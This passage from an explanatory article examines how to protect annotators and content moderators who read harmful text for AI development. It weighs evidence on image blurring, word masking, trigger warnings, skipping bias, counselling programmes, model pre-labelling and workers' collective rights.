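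Having people read less avoids this problem. Kirk and colleagues suggest active learning, in which software picks the texts whose labels would improve a model most, so that people need to label fewer. They add that engineers can build and test programs on harmless dummy text and use the real data only at the end.

Mixing harmful texts with harmless ones reduces how many harmful texts an annotator reads per hour, but not the total number that someone has to read. If one text in five is harmful, an annotator who reads 200 a day sees 40 harmful ones. Glaese and colleagues suspect that mixing helped their annotators, but Kirk and colleagues point out that people may be less prepared for harmful text they aren't expecting. A warning at the start of a mixed batch would at least tell annotators that some of it may be upsetting.

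### Blurring images and masking words

Content moderators at Facebook can blur images or view them in shades of grey. To find out if this helps, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images in their original form, in grey or blurred. Most of the images were disturbing, and participants had to decide whether each broke Facebook's rules. Afterwards, they read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

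Participants' mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither blurring nor greyscale reduced unwanted memories. People who saw blurred images reported 42% more of these memories than people who saw the originals, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 6% fewer to 112% more. If the difference is real, it may be because people had to imagine what they couldn't see. They rated their effort to picture the missing details at 3.8 out of 4.

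In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images, and 70% chose the originals. Those who chose blurred or grey images fared no better in mood or anxiety than those who chose the originals. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because people who expected to be upset may have been more likely to choose a modified version, which could hide a benefit.

Earlier trials that Lewitzka and colleagues review had more encouraging results. In one, moderators worked with unmodified images for two weeks and then with modified ones for two more. The 76 who switched to grey images reported more positive feelings, but the 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Negative feelings didn't change in either group. Everyone saw the original images first, so people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In another trial, people who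 could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive than people who saw the originals, but people with a fixed blur did not, so control may have mattered more than the blur itself.

The equivalent for text is to mask harmful words, for example by replacing a racial slur with "[SLUR]". Kirk and colleagues suggest considering this but warn that it may interfere with annotation. Under *HarmPot*'s rules, a post that uses slurs against a community usually scores 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. An annotator who saw only the placeholder could still apply that rule, but couldn't tell how vicious the slur was, or whether the writer belonged to the group and was using the word affectionately.

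Masking would also do little to protect Sama's workers, because the passages they read were upsetting for the events they described. Hiding enough of a passage to make those events unclear would prevent annotators from classifying it, and might lead them to imagine something worse.

A trial could randomly assign annotators to see the full text, text with masked words, or masked text that they can uncover with a click. It should measure unwanted memories, mood, and accuracy on texts that experts have already labelled. Masking offers little protection if people uncover nearly every word. If they rarely uncover words but still label accurately, they didn't need the hidden words to do the task.

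### Do warnings help?

Content warnings are easy to add, but they don't seem to make upsetting material easier to bear. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of 12 reports. Warnings had no effect on people's emotional reaction to the material, and made them feel worse while they waited to see it. They also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made people more likely to look at it.

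*Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect* describes six experiments with college students and internet users, in which any benefit from warnings was tiny. All participants saw the negative material, whether or not they had received a warning, so the experiments tested whether warnings prepare people for such material but not whether they help people avoid it.

For annotators, the more important purpose of a content warning is to let them decide whether to take the job. Someone who has recently lost a relative to suicide can turn down a task about suicide only if the advertisement mentions it. Once annotators have accepted the task and turned down other work, a warning gives them little choice. Developers should keep using warnings, but shouldn't count them as protection for people who have to read the text anyway.

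Previews have a similar limitation. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers could skip a conversation after seeing part of it, but that part could itself be upsetting. One annotator told Glaese and colleagues that even being asked to consider a task could be triggering, despite the option to skip it. Letting people rule out topics when they sign up would avoid this if the software can recognise those topics.

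### Who judges the text that others skip?

Letting people skip texts can change the labels, because those who skip may judge differently from those who don't. Kirk and colleagues cite one study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. In another, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. If the people most disturbed by hateful text are the most likely to skip it, the remaining labels will be too lenient.

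Suppose 40 of 100 annotators find a certain kind of abuse upsetting. Of these, 90% would label a particular text harmful, compared with 60% of the others. If everyone judges the text, 72% call it harmful. If half of the upset annotators skip it, the figure falls to 67.5%, and if all of them do, it falls to 60%. Adding annotators wouldn't correct this, because the same kinds of people would skip.

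Developers can partly correct for skipping if they record it. In the example, they could give double weight to each upset annotator who stayed, which would bring the figure back to 72%. They would need to know which annotators find the material upsetting, perhaps from a survey at the start of the project. The correction also assumes that the upset annotators who stay judge the text as those who left would have, and it's impossible if all the upset annotators have left.

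Another option is to use skips as a warning sign, since a text that many people refuse to read is probably upsetting. But people also skip texts because they're long or boring. Asking for a reason would help separate these cases, but it could pressure annotators to justify themselves or reveal something private. A single optional button, such as "I'd rather not read this", would require less explanation from them.

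Letting people choose their own topics can also leave gaps in the data. When Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers sorted 1,000 sampled attacks by subject, child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common. Attackers may have avoided these subjects because they found them disturbing, or may not have thought of them. Developers who need examples could hire people who have agreed to work on a particular subject, and give them stronger support and tighter limits.

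Skipping can cost annotators money even when there is no official penalty. An annotator who earns $1 per conversation and takes three minutes to rate each one makes $20 an hour. If they also spend 30 seconds previewing and skipping another conversation for each one they rate, they make about $17.14 an hour. Hourly pay removes this cost, but only if managers don't also judge annotators by how many texts they finish.

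### Counselling, colleagues and training

It's hard to show that counselling works. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a study of content moderators in which talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were both associated with less distress, but using those services was not. Counselling may still have helped, because people tend to seek help when they are already struggling. If moderators with severe symptoms see a therapist and improve to an average level, a survey will find no difference between them and everyone else.

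Many moderators don't use the services they have. Some worry about traumatising the therapist with descriptions of what they've seen, and others don't want to revisit it. Contract workers may have no access. One moderator had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Gillespie and colleagues add that relentless performance targets and insecure jobs can keep red-teamers from using counselling that is officially available.

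*HarmPot*'s compulsory weekly meeting solves part of this problem, because nobody has to ask for help and everybody has time to attend. But it may be a burden for people who would rather leave work at work. It could also affect the labels, since annotators who discuss a post may come to agree about it. Discussing posts only after everyone has labelled them would keep those labels independent, but it could still influence how people judge later posts.

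The largest of these studies of a support programme comes from the outsourcing company TaskUs. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of the company's moderators, who could attend regular sessions during paid time on skills such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was 80% to 90%. The moderators filled in questionnaires in their first three months and again after 5 to 10 months, and 131 of them did so a third time after 11 to 16 months.

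Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low. Among the moderators with a third result, burnout rose by about one point over the whole period, and satisfaction from helping people fell by about one and a half. The researchers, who work for TaskUs, call the stable trauma scores evidence of the programme's "protective effect", but acknowledge that they can't draw firm causal conclusions without a control group.

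There are other reasons to doubt that the programme kept the scores low. TaskUs screens applicants psychologically, so its moderators may cope better than most people would. Some had also been in the job for up to three months before their first questionnaire, so it could have missed early harm.

Moderators who were doing badly may also have been more likely to leave. The published averages imply that the 180 without a third result had an average burnout score of 19.4 on the second questionnaire, compared with 17.7 for the 131 with one. Some of the 180 had started too late to reach the third questionnaire, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

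The results for general stress also offer only limited reassurance. On a scale from 0 to 40, where moderate stress starts at 14, newcomers averaged 12.0 and moderators at the last stage averaged 15.1. Savio and colleagues report no significant change from one stage to the next, but no moderator had scores for both the first and last stages, so they couldn't test the difference between those two. That difference may reflect a real rise in stress or a difference between the people who answered.

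Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny moderators support in order to create a control group. They suggest comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one. A company could also give everyone counselling and randomly assign moderators to start the training in either the first month or the fourth. Comparing the two groups in the third month would show whether the training helps, and everyone would eventually receive it.

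Well-meant measures need testing because they can increase stress. In an earlier experiment that Savio and colleagues describe, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring images during their breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* also concludes that researchers need to evaluate wellbeing services more broadly.

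### Letting models read the worst text

A language model can label harmful text without becoming distressed, so developers could use one to spare people from reading most of it. In an early version of this approach, Ganguli and colleagues used a reward model to score all 38,961 attacks for harm, while human reviewers read only 1,000. People still need to check a model's labels, because the reward model's scores only loosely matched the attackers' own ratings of success, and LLM judges have biases too.

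Suppose a developer has 100,000 texts, of which 5,000 are harmful. A model labels 90,000 with confidence and passes the other 10,000, including 3,000 of the harmful ones, to people. People also check a random 2% of the confident labels, or 1,800 texts, of which about 40 are harmful.

| | People label everything | A model labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that people read | 100,000 | 11,800 |
| Harmful texts among them | 5,000 | About 3,040 |
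| Share that is harmful | 5% | About 26% |

Annotators as a group read far less, including about 40% fewer harmful texts. But a larger share of the remaining texts is harmful, so an annotator who still reads 200 texts a day sees about 52 harmful ones instead of 10. Fewer people would do the work, but it would be worse for each of them. The developer could prevent this by giving each person fewer texts and a shorter shift for the same pay, or by adding harmless texts to the batch.

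Social media shows that this concern is realistic. Software removes most rule-breaking content, but according to Lewitzka and colleagues, each human moderator still assesses roughly 700 to 2,000 less clear-cut cases a day. Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation can make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from protecting them. They also doubt that companies can ever fully automate judgements about what is harmful, because the topics and people's standards keep changing.

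### Turning protections into rights

All the protections described here depend on what an employer or research team chooses to offer. Glaese and colleagues had an independent ethics committee review their study, including pay, and DeepMind's policy required at least a living wage. Zaghouani recommends that an ethics board approve the plans for annotators' wellbeing before annotation begins on any mental health dataset. An annotator who works for a contractor may have no such committee to turn to.

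Responsibility is harder to assign when one company buys the labels and another employs the annotators, as with OpenAI and Sama. The buyer's deadline and budget can determine whether the contractor is able to shorten shifts. A contract that specifies only the number of labels gives the contractor a reason to save money on protection. The contract could instead include breaks and counselling in the price and let an outsider check that annotators receive them.

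AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that data workers should be able to organise and bargain collectively without fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Workers could then compare conditions and push for protections that a single annotator would struggle to win, such as hourly pay, the right to refuse a topic without losing income, or counselling that continues after the contract ends.

Confidentiality rules could protect company secrets without isolating annotators. A company may have good reasons to keep its prompts and unreleased models secret, but an annotator can tell a partner or therapist that the day's texts were about child abuse without revealing either. Non-disclosure agreements could explicitly allow such conversations, which would cost employers very little and make it easier for annotators to get support from friends and family.
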